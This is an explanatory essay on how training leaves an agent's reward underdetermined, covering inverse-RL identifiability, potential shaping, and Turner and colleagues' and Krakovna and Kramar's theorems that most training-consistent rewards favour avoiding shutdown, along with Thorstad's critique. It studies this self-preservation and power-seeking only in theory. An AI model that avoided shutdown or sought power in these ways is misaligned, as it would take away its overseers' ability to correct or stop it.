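# Reward underdetermination outside training and what it predicts about shutdown

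## What does training leave open about an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward supplied by engineers. It is used to train game-playing systems, robots and, together with other methods, chatbots. Training tests the agent only in the situations it meets during training. An agent that behaves perfectly in all of them may have learned the goal its designers intended, or one of many other goals that lead to the same behaviour in those situations. These goals can lead to different behaviour when the agent meets something new.

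Researchers have paid particular attention to one new situation, the first time an agent could let itself be switched off or avoid it. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), two researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proved in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that under certain assumptions, most of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes one of those assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Their disagreement is about probabilities over reward functions.

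### States, actions and returns

Imagine a mail robot that starts each day in a corridor. It can wait there or enter the mail room, and once in the mail room it stays. The corridor and the mail room are *states*. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Waiting and entering are *actions*. After each action, the robot receives a number, the *reward* for the state it is now in, which is 0 for the corridor and 1 for the mail room. A *reward function* assigns a reward to every state.

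Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, reduce goal-directed learning to three signals passing between an agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. This arrangement is formally called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the computation of reward as part of the environment, outside the agent. This framework does not guarantee that a copy of the reward function ends up inside the agent.

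A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *return* is the total reward from some moment on, where each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, a robot that enters the mail room at once gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it waits one step first, it gets the same rewards one step later, for a return of 9. If it waits forever, its return is 0. Entering at once is therefore *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return ("expected" because in most environments actions have uncertain results).

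*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the highest total any action can give, counting the immediate reward plus the value of the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ. For the corridor, the value is the larger of 1 + 0.9 × 10 and 0 + 0.9 × 10, which is 10. The discount factor matters a great deal in the shutdown argument because it sets how much an open-ended future is worth relative to a single reward. The mail room's stream of rewards is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

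### Rewards that fit the training

The building also has another wing, with a stairwell from which the robot can go up to the roof or down to the basement. Once it reaches either one, it stays there. No action in the corridor or the mail room leads to that wing, so the robot never sees it in training.

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent takes the best available action in every visited state. The members of this set are the training-consistent rewards.

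| State | Visited in training? | "Up" reward | "Down" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Mail room | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Stairwell | no | 0 | 0 |
| Roof | no | 2 | 0 |
| Basement | no | 0 | 2 |

The up reward and the down reward both make the mail room worth 10 and a step's delay worth 9, and no record of the robot's training, however long, is evidence for one over the other. But if the robot is placed in the stairwell, the best action under one reward is the opposite of the best action under the other. Going up returns 20 and going down returns 0 under the up reward, and these returns are swapped under the down reward.

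The full set is much larger than this. Membership depends on behaviour, so the numbers for the visited states need not match the ones used in training. For example, a corridor worth 3 and a mail room worth 5 would produce the same choice. The training behaviour requires only that the mail room be worth at least as much as the corridor, and the other three entries can be anything.

That last claim holds only because the stairwell is in another wing. Suppose the corridor had a door to the stairwell that the robot always left shut. Under the up reward, going through the door and up to the roof is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, which beats the mail room's 10, so a robot with that reward would have used the door. Neither column of the table would then belong in the set, even though the robot never saw the roof or the basement. Krakovna and Kramar shuffle rewards freely among unvisited states and treat the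 result as still training-consistent. If "best available" means highest return, that step requires that there be no such untried door, or none worth opening, and they don't list this assumption.

In another respect, their definition is stricter than real training because it requires exact optimality, which deep learning seldom reaches. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that a candidate perform well on the training data, so more candidates qualify.

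Where an agent trains matters more than how much it trains, because more practice in the same environments does not shrink the set of rewards consistent with its training. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes a related point about a learner that infers a reward from ideal feedback. If one environment does not exercise everything the reward depends on, some ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback. In the paper's example, two grid worlds have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in one recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves ambiguity that can cause failures when the learner is moved.

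### Three meanings of "learned reward"

The phrase "learned reward" has three uses that are easy to run together.

A *reward model* is a network that engineers train to predict human judgements of, say, a chatbot's answers. They then use its predictions as the training reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in their account of how very capable systems might come about. Anyone with access to the network can get a number for a new input, though the number may be a bad one. Reward modelling leaves engineers uncertain about the true reward function, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses that uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. Although the reward model is itself learned, it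 supplies the training reward for the chatbot, which may end up pursuing something else.

An *inferred reward* comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which takes an expert's demonstrations and finds a reward function that explains them. Demonstrations underdetermine the reward because two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour generate the same data, and no statistical method can separate them from that data alone (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *GIFT* (2026) describes the practical problem for robots. The demonstrations cover only some states, so the robot infers a reward that accounts for them but gives unreliable results for unfamiliar objects and layouts.

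An *attributed goal* describes an agent after training and is judged by how well it predicts what the agent does. Shah and colleagues call behaviour in a given setting consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally. Krakovna and Kramar, by contrast, assume that training leaves the agent with internal representations of the outcomes it favours and disfavours. For simplicity, they treat this as equivalent to learning a reward function.

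If something inside the mail robot ranks outcomes and guides its choices by that ranking, it will presumably guide the robot in the stairwell as well as in the corridor. But if the robot only behaves in the corridor as though it wanted the mail room, we can't predict from that what it will do in the stairwell. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks without an explicit planning component contain such a mechanism.

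Krakovna and Kramar's stronger form of the shutdown theorem and Thorstad's objection to the theorem both concern attributed goals. So do experiments on trained agents, such as one in the video game CoinRun where an agent ignored a displaced coin and went to the end of the level. Most theorems about which rewards are indistinguishable given the data come from work on inferred rewards. They also apply to attributed goals, because an observer inferring a trained agent's goal from its behaviour is doing inverse reinforcement learning on the agent. Proposals for machines that stay unsure what people want also involve inferred rewards, with the machine as the observer.

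### Incomplete feedback and wrong feedback

A robot can go wrong on the roof even if no one made a mistake in its training reward. Every reward it received could be exactly what its designers intended and still leave open the choice between roof and basement. This is underdetermination, in which the feedback is correct but incomplete.

Suppose instead that the designers want mail delivered and wire the reward to a motion sensor at the mail-room door. A robot that parks in the doorway and waves an arm scores well. Here the training reward is misspecified, meaning that the robot received wrong feedback in a state it visited. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case in which engineers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp, and the human supervisors rewarded it. A careful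 auditor could find that trick in the training records, but would find no such error there in the roof case.

Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent has received correct feedback but competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. The definition requires competence, so it excludes a robot that rolls into the stairwell wall and stays there. That robot has also failed to generalise, but no one would say it is pursuing a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly from the imperfect version. Better judges would have helped in the claw example, but the roof example requires either training that includes the stairwell or some reason to expect that the agent will carry over what it learned in the corridor.

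### Whose probabilities?

An observer who knows only which rewards are consistent with training cannot say which way the robot will turn. Assigning probabilities to those rewards and updating on the training record does not solve this. The robot's training behaviour was equally likely under the up reward and the down reward, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, leaves the ratio between them unchanged. An observer who began at three to one for the up reward is still at three to one. Training can eliminate reward functions that do not fit, but the relative probabilities of those that remain come from what the observer assumed beforehand. The observer's probability that the robot goes up is the total probability of the remaining rewards that favour going up.

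These weights are the *analyst's prior*. They are supposed to reflect a fact about learning systems. According to Shah and colleagues, which of several well-fitting solutions a network reaches depends on its inductive biases (a learning method's preferences among solutions that fit equally well) and on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. Krakovna and Kramar instead make the simplifying assumption that training draws the agent's goal uniformly from the training-compatible set. This is the assumption Thorstad disputes, and he calls it Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward.

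An agent may also have its own probabilities about which reward function is the right one to pursue. These probabilities are the *agent's prior*. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's true reward as a random variable because the agent does not know it.

The robot's behaviour depends on whether the uncertainty about its reward is the analyst's or its own. If we add a landing to the stairwell where the robot can earn 1.5 a step under either reward, staying there is worth 15 in all. An analyst who gives the up reward and the down reward a probability of one half each is considering two possible robots, each certain of its goal. One goes up for 20 and the other goes down for 20, so neither stays on the landing. If a single robot instead gives each reward a probability of one half and can't learn anything more before it chooses, going up and going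 down are each worth (20 + 0)/2 = 10 to it in expectation, so it stays on the landing for 15.

The two priors are easy to confuse. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) presents the theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Krakovna and Kramar build on, and describes the probabilities in them as the agent's credences. But power in those theorems is calculated by finding the best achievable return under each reward function separately, then averaging those returns. In the stairwell example this gives 20, the average for the analyst's two robots, whereas the one unsure robot can expect at most 15. Later in the paper, Thorstad interprets the worry as being about the agents that slightly different training might have produced, and on that reading the probabilities are an analyst's credences.

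### Three rooms and an off switch

A slightly larger case is enough for the shutdown argument. Suppose an agent has finished training and is in a state it never visited, with no path between that state and any training state in either direction. It can shut down, or it can enter room A, B or C. If it enters a room, it stays there and collects that room's reward at every step. If it shuts down, it collects the shutdown reward only once. As in Krakovna and Kramar's setting, no reward is negative.

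| Choice | What the agent collects | Return | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | d once, then nothing | d | d |
| Room A | a at every step | a/(1 − γ) | 10a |
| Room B | b at every step | b/(1 − γ) | 10b |
| Room C | c at every step | c/(1 − γ) | 10c |

Rewarding shutdown only once is a modelling choice. In Turner and colleagues' model, as Thorstad presents it, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, and the agent keeps receiving that state's reward. Shutdown would then return d/(1 − γ), calculated the same way as the return from a room.

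Training does not constrain a, b, c or d, so any four nonnegative values are training-consistent. In the single-payment version with γ = 0.9, a = 1, b = c = 0 and d = 5, the agent enters room A for a return of 10. If d is 12 instead, it shuts down.

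## Which reward functions can data not tell apart?

An observer who watched the mail robot forever, in every state, and recorded its behaviour without error still could not tell which reward function it is maximising. The simplest obstacle is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every policy a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, a set that always includes the zero reward. To choose one, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy's return exceeds those of the alternatives by the widest margin. The demonstrations do not support this criterion over any other.

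An optimal agent's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much, so several of the stronger results assume a noisier agent. An *entropy-regularised* agent gets a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for keeping its choices random. Its best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking that action and continuing well afterwards. With λ = 1 and two actions to choose from, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time if their values differ by 1, and about 88% if they differ by 2, so an observer can infer the size of the gap from how often the agent chooses each action. Constant rewards, including zero, can no longer explain all behaviour, as Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but much ambiguity remains.

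### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to rewrite a reward function that leaves the optimal policies alone in every environment. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action and s′ is the state it reaches, so the reward now attaches to a move and no longer to a state alone. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

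[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. The remainder depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from a given state changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

Take the mail robot with γ = 0.9, and give the corridor a potential of 5 and the mail room a potential of 20.

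| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Corridor to mail room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 14 |
| Mail room to mail room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −1 |

Entering at once now returns 14 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 14 − 9 = 5. Waiting one step first returns −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, and waiting forever returns −5. All three returns are 5 lower than before. An observer who settled on the shaped reward would believe that the robot is penalised for every step in the mail room, and would still predict its behaviour perfectly.

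Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can change the optimal policy in some environment. But an observer usually has only one environment, and more reward functions share the same optimal policy there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them. We can construct each one by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and every other action achieves less. The shortfall can be any size, because an optimal agent never takes those other actions and so never shows how bad they are.

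### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that maps the true reward to data. This lets them compare demonstrations with other sources, such as human judgements about which of two runs is better.

When an action has an uncertain result, only its average reward affects the agent's choices, so the rewards for individual results can change without affecting those choices if the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a *redistribution*. For example, if a lever opens a left or right room with equal chance, the average reward for pulling it is 5 whether the two rooms give rewards of 4 and 6 or 10 and 0.

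| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| A noisy judge's comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for moves that cannot happen |
| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping with potential zero at the starting states; rewards for moves out of reach |
| A noisy judge's comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with one common potential for all starting states; rewards for moves out of reach |
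| Runs by a noisily rational demonstrator | All shaping; all redistribution; rewards for moves out of reach |
| Runs by an optimal demonstrator | Every change that keeps the demonstrator's choices optimal where it goes, and almost everything elsewhere |

The noisy judge picks the better run with a probability that grows with the gap in returns, following the same exponential rule as the noisy agent. This makes its choices more informative than a perfect judge's. Given runs worth 10 and 9, the noisy judge prefers the better run about 73 per cent of the time, and given runs worth 10 and 1, it does so almost always. A perfect judge gives the same verdict in both cases, so the observer learns which run is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that the noisy judge's advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on repeating each comparison without limit, which is impossible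 when collecting human judgements.

The bottom row describes an agent that behaves optimally in training and that an observer sees only in the states it visits. Krakovna and Kramar start from this case. Outside those states the reward can take any value, with one exception, which Skalse and colleagues describe. The reward for a move out of the visited region may have to offset the rewards that lie beyond it. For example, the untried stairwell door is worth 18 to the robot under the up reward, while the mail room is worth 10. The up reward stays consistent with training if going through the door carries a penalty of 8 or more. A model like Krakovna and Kramar's, where no reward is negative, rules out such a penalty.

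### When a second environment removes the ambiguity

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much an observer has to add to make the reward recoverable. Their agent is entropy-regularised, and the observer knows its policy in every state exactly. Pick any function v that assigns a value to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy π and those values:

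f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

So the observed policy does not restrict v. This matches a count of the unknowns. With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 2 independent probabilities per state, or 10 in total, since the third follows from the other two. That leaves 5 free numbers, one for each state.

An agent may favor an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and you can't tell from one policy how much each contributes. A second discount factor can separate them. Suppose a route gives a reward of x at once and y one step later, and the agent's choice frequencies show that at γ = 0.9 it values this route 10 above a route that gives no reward. Then x + 0.9y = 10, which has many solutions, including x = 10, y = 0 and x = 1, y = 10. If an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.5 values the route at 6,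 then x + 0.5y = 6. Subtracting gives 0.4y = 4, so y = 10 and x = 1. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, generally determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the two problems differ enough for the equations to be independent. They contrast this with earlier work by Kareem Amin, Satinder Singh and colleagues on agents without the entropy bonus, where observing the agent in suitably chosen environments determines a reward over states up to a constant and a scale.

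The theorem requires two agents with the same reward. Anyone can place a trained network in a second environment, but training has already set its discount factor. Engineers could train another network with a different discount factor, but it might not learn the same reward as the first.

Data from one environment can sometimes determine the reward up to a constant. Kim and colleagues show when this happens for entropy-regularised agents in environments where actions have certain results and the agent can get from any state and action to any other. Given a long enough run, the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A robot that has to alternate between upstairs and downstairs at every step fails this condition, because all its loops have even length. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every upstairs reward and subtracting 10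 from every downstairs reward never changes its behaviour, since the discounted loss at the next step, 0.9 × 10 = 9, cancels the 9 gained upstairs. If the robot could stand still in even one place, that would create a loop of length 1, and the condition would hold. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

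They also give a case in which demonstrations are useless for inferring the reward function. If every action sends the agent to a random state, the agent can do nothing to reach one state more often than another. It will therefore behave the same way whether one state is worth 10 more than all the others or all states are worth the same.

None of these theorems applies to a state in which the observer never sees the agent act. Cao and colleagues treat it as obvious that no one can identify the reward of a state the agent cannot access, because there is no information about actions there. Kim and colleagues' exact condition excludes environments with a shutdown state, because an agent that has shut down cannot return to any other state.

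Even a modest change of environment can leave the data unable to determine which action is best. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave redistribution open, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Suppose someone repairs the lever so that it always opens the left room. Pulling it is now worth 4 under one candidate and 10 under the other, though the two were indistinguishable before. An agent that could get 7 by leaving the lever alone should leave it under the first candidate and pull it under the second. This result depends on letting rewards vary with where an action happens to lead. Skalse and colleagues also say that no guarantee is possible when the new environment has very different reachable states, and that the learned reward there will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive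 bias.

### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

So far, the observer has known how the agent chooses actions given its reward, whether optimally or with noise of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, with all its biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy.

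For any reward function there is then a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The mail robot may plan well and want to deliver mail. It may look only one step ahead and have a reward of 1 for exactly the actions it takes. It may have no preferences and a planner that outputs this one policy whatever the reward. Or it may want to avoid the mail room but always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Watching the robot in more environments may not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever it does next.

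Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest pair of reward and planner makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. The degenerate pairs need a program barely longer than the one for the policy alone, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also barely changes its length, since a program can do this with a couple of minus signs. They further conjecture, with qualitative support, that the pair a person would endorse is markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair is short.

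Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper can do when it knows nothing about the reward. For any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst shortfall possible. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they think people already share when they judge one another.

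Krakovna and Kramar avoid the problem by assuming that the agent acts optimally for its learned reward. This assumption is easier to defend for a trained program than for a person, because training selects for high reward and engineers can inspect the algorithm. But it is still an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and an inference that relies on it would fail if the agent avoided shutdown by mistake.

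### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Ambiguity about a reward matters only if the rewards that fit the data disagree about something the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a precise test, in which the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same answer to the observer's question.

Shaping passes this test when the reward is used to choose actions, as the mail room with the fine showed. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough to compute an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. The perfect judge is an exception because it reveals only the order of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, and someone who knows only their order assigns them 0, 9 and 10. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on either set of rewards, which is better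 than getting the middle outcome for certain, since that is truly worth 4. Someone using the assigned rewards would value the middle outcome at 9 and wrongly choose it.

Harmful ambiguity can arise without noise or chance. Suppose that in the mail robot's training, each room has either both mail and a blue door or neither. Let the reward for being in a room be a weight on mail if mail is present, plus a weight on blue doors if the door is blue. Even an observer who could read the exact reward at every step of training would learn only that the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the robot then faces two new rooms, one with mail and a grey door, the other with a blue door and no mail.

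| Weight on mail | Weight on blue door | Mail room in training | Mail, grey door | No mail, blue door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The robot goes to the mail if the weight on mail is above 0.5 and to the blue door if it is below. The choice depends on the difference between the weights, and the sum carries no information about the difference. The coin and the end of the level in CoinRun were a similar pair.

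*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that data from a single environment cannot determine a combination of reward weights if the differences in features between possible runs give no information about it. An experiment on 200 randomly generated layouts confirmed that the ambiguity varies with the layout. A single training room with mail behind a grey door would resolve the ambiguity for the robot. But someone has to think of door colour first, and a network trained on camera images could use any of thousands of such features.

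*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes partial identifiability as the main obstacle to wider uses of learned rewards, such as transferring behaviour to a new environment. The paper introduces a quantitative framework for the problem. Practitioners need one because the differences between the reward functions that fit the data may be trivial or ruinous.

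Finite data add a difficulty that the theorems about unlimited data leave out, which is that an inferred reward can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in some states. Suppose engineers infer a reward from records in which the robot spends one step in a thousand on the roof. The true reward there is 0, the inferred reward is 50, and the inferred reward is exact everywhere else. The average error is 50/1000 = 0.05 a step, which looks small beside the mail room's reward of 1. But a robot that optimises the inferred reward, and can reach either place, will go to the roof and stay there, earning no true reward. The average error was small because the old policy rarely visited the roof. An average error below 0.001 would prevent this, since the robot prefers the roof to the mail room only if the roof's inferred reward is above 1. But no average error, however low, limits the error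 in a state that never appears in the records.

### Adding a constant

Being switched on is a feature too, and one that every training state may share. Its weight then acts as a constant k that the agent collects at every step, whatever it does. Cao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both count a reward as identified when only such a constant is missing, on the grounds that it makes no difference to behaviour. When every course of action lasts equally long, they are right. Over T steps the constant adds

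k + γk + … + γ^(T−1)k = k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy, and over an endless run it adds k/(1 − γ). The ranking of policies is the same as before.

Shutdown changes the length of the run. In the three-room example the agent collects the shutdown reward d once, so the constant raises the return from shutting down by k. It raises the return from room A by k/(1 − γ). The advantage of room A over shutdown therefore goes from a/(1 − γ) − d to

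a/(1 − γ) − d + kγ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the extra term is 9k. With a = 1, b = c = 0 and d = 12, the agent shuts down, because shutting down returns 12 and room A returns 10. If we add 1 to all four rewards, shutting down returns 13 and room A returns 20, so the agent enters the room. Any constant above 2/9 reverses the choice. A negative constant makes a short run more attractive.

Potential shaping explains where the invariance fails. Adding k to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. But Skalse and colleagues' definition requires a potential of zero in terminal states, after which the agent receives no reward, and shutdown is terminal here. Proper shaping would therefore add k/(1 − γ) to the shutdown reward, which is 10 when k = 1, to make up for the rewards the agent misses on later steps. Shutting down would then return 22 against the room's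 20, preserving the original margin of 2. Adding only 1 to the shutdown reward gives a return of 13, so the agent prefers the room. If the agent instead receives the shutdown reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, both options gain k/(1 − γ) and the constant doesn't change the agent's preference.

Data can determine the constant k if they include choices about how long to continue. If a robot could end some of its training runs early, and sometimes did, its choices would give evidence about what a further step is worth to it. Comparisons can also determine k if some are between stretches of different lengths, since k cancels out when the lengths are equal. The reward can be recovered completely from the noisy judge in the top row of the table because that judge's comparisons include stretches of different lengths, such as a single move against no move.

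If an agent has never had such a choice, whoever is making the prediction has to supply the constant. One analyst might assume that each of the four rewards lies between 0 and 1, and another that each lies between 1 and 2, with the same spread. They would make the same predictions about which room the agent prefers, but different predictions about how likely it is to shut down.

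## Why would most training-consistent rewards favour avoiding shutdown?

We can count how many reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown without agreeing on how large the agent's unvisited rewards are. Suppose that in the three-room example, one of the four options (the three rooms and shutdown) has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and each option is equally likely to have the 1. The agent then enters a room three times in four and shuts down one time in four, because there are three rooms and one shutdown state. The formal argument that trained agents tend to avoid shutdown builds on this count by holding the reward values fixed and varying which states they belong to.

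### Orbits and majorities

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at NeurIPS 2021) turned the count into a theorem about optimal policies. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its values among the states. Over four options, the values (0, 0, 0, 1) have an orbit of 4 reward functions, and (1, 2, 3, 4) have an orbit of 24.

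Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as the second. They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot and the favoured option wins or draws. Because a draw is allowed, "most" can mean exactly half. The definition compares a reward function only with its own rearrangements, so it applies equally to large and small rewards.

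One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost will catch Pac-Man if he goes left, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple, and these are the three ways the game can end. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible reward functions, and the ghost has the highest value in two of them. In either of those two, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry the best ending, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple the best. Each reward function that favours the ghost therefore has two counterparts that favour staying alive, and all four counterparts are different.

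The general theorem extends the fruit example to cases where the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. Each action leaves the agent with a set of ways to spread its future time over states, with later visits discounted. Suppose the set for going right contains a copy of the set for going left, with other states in place of those on the left. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. This works at every discount factor, provided the agent can't reach either group of states by some other action.

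The copy must also match in timing, and few environments meet this condition exactly. Suppose the ghost is one step away and the fruit is three steps away, with nothing of value in between, and the chosen ending gives its reward at every step from then on. At a discount factor of 0.6, the two extra steps multiply the fruit's value by 0.6² = 0.36. A cherry worth 10 now counts for 3.6, so Pac-Man prefers a ghost worth 5. He now walks into the ghost in four of the six cases, which reverses the majority.

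For shutdown, Turner and colleagues therefore consider an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, so no finite delay matters. They prove that for most reward functions, such an agent does not end up staying forever in any given state if there are others where it could stay. A robot might still pass through a spot in the middle of a room. But it can't leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. They expect a similar result for discount factors close to 1, but leave the proof to future work.

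They also show that the option with more power, meaning the best achievable return averaged over reward functions, is not always more likely to be optimal. In their counterexample, an agent can move to a place from which it can reach three final states, or go directly to a place from which it can reach only two of them. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and there is almost no discounting, the first place has power 3/4 and the second has power 2/3. But the direct move is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best final state is one of those two with that probability, and the other route to it is longer.

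Turner and colleagues point out that the voting definition gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice. For example, designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one by shuffling values.

### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument does not require an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability of choosing each option. The procedure is *retargetable* from option A to option B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

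If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same result, then in each orbit the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. The proof is the same as for Pac-Man, because each parameter that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B. So at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours B or is indifferent. In Pac-Man, n is 2, so the bound is 2/3.

The table shows what three agents choose under each of the six reward functions. One picks the ending with the highest value, another picks the one with the lowest, and the third chooses at random among all endings worth at least 3.

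| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Picks the highest | Picks the lowest | Picks any worth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost | cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost | cherry or apple |

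Averaged over the table, each agent picks the ghost a third of the time. For the last agent, this is half of four cases out of six. An agent that looks only at the values of the endings has no other way to tell them apart, so it must pick each ending equally often across a complete orbit. The fraction comes from the number of endings and has little to do with the agent's intelligence. An agent that always goes left, regardless of the reward function, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

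The fraction depends on what the analyst counts. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the agent chooses by the reward attached to each action, it will usually do something else, because only one of the five actions is climbing down. But if it chooses by the reward attached to the final screen of the game, it will usually climb down, because a living player can reach far more final screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice.

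Thorstad uses the same dependence against the shutdown argument. In his Dreamland problem, engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of every other region, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For instance, if nine dream states and three rooms all have distinct values, the best state is in Dreamland in three quarters of the ways to assign those values to the states. Thorstad concludes that either engineers can remove the danger by adding harmless states, or a sophisticated agent would value all those states alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

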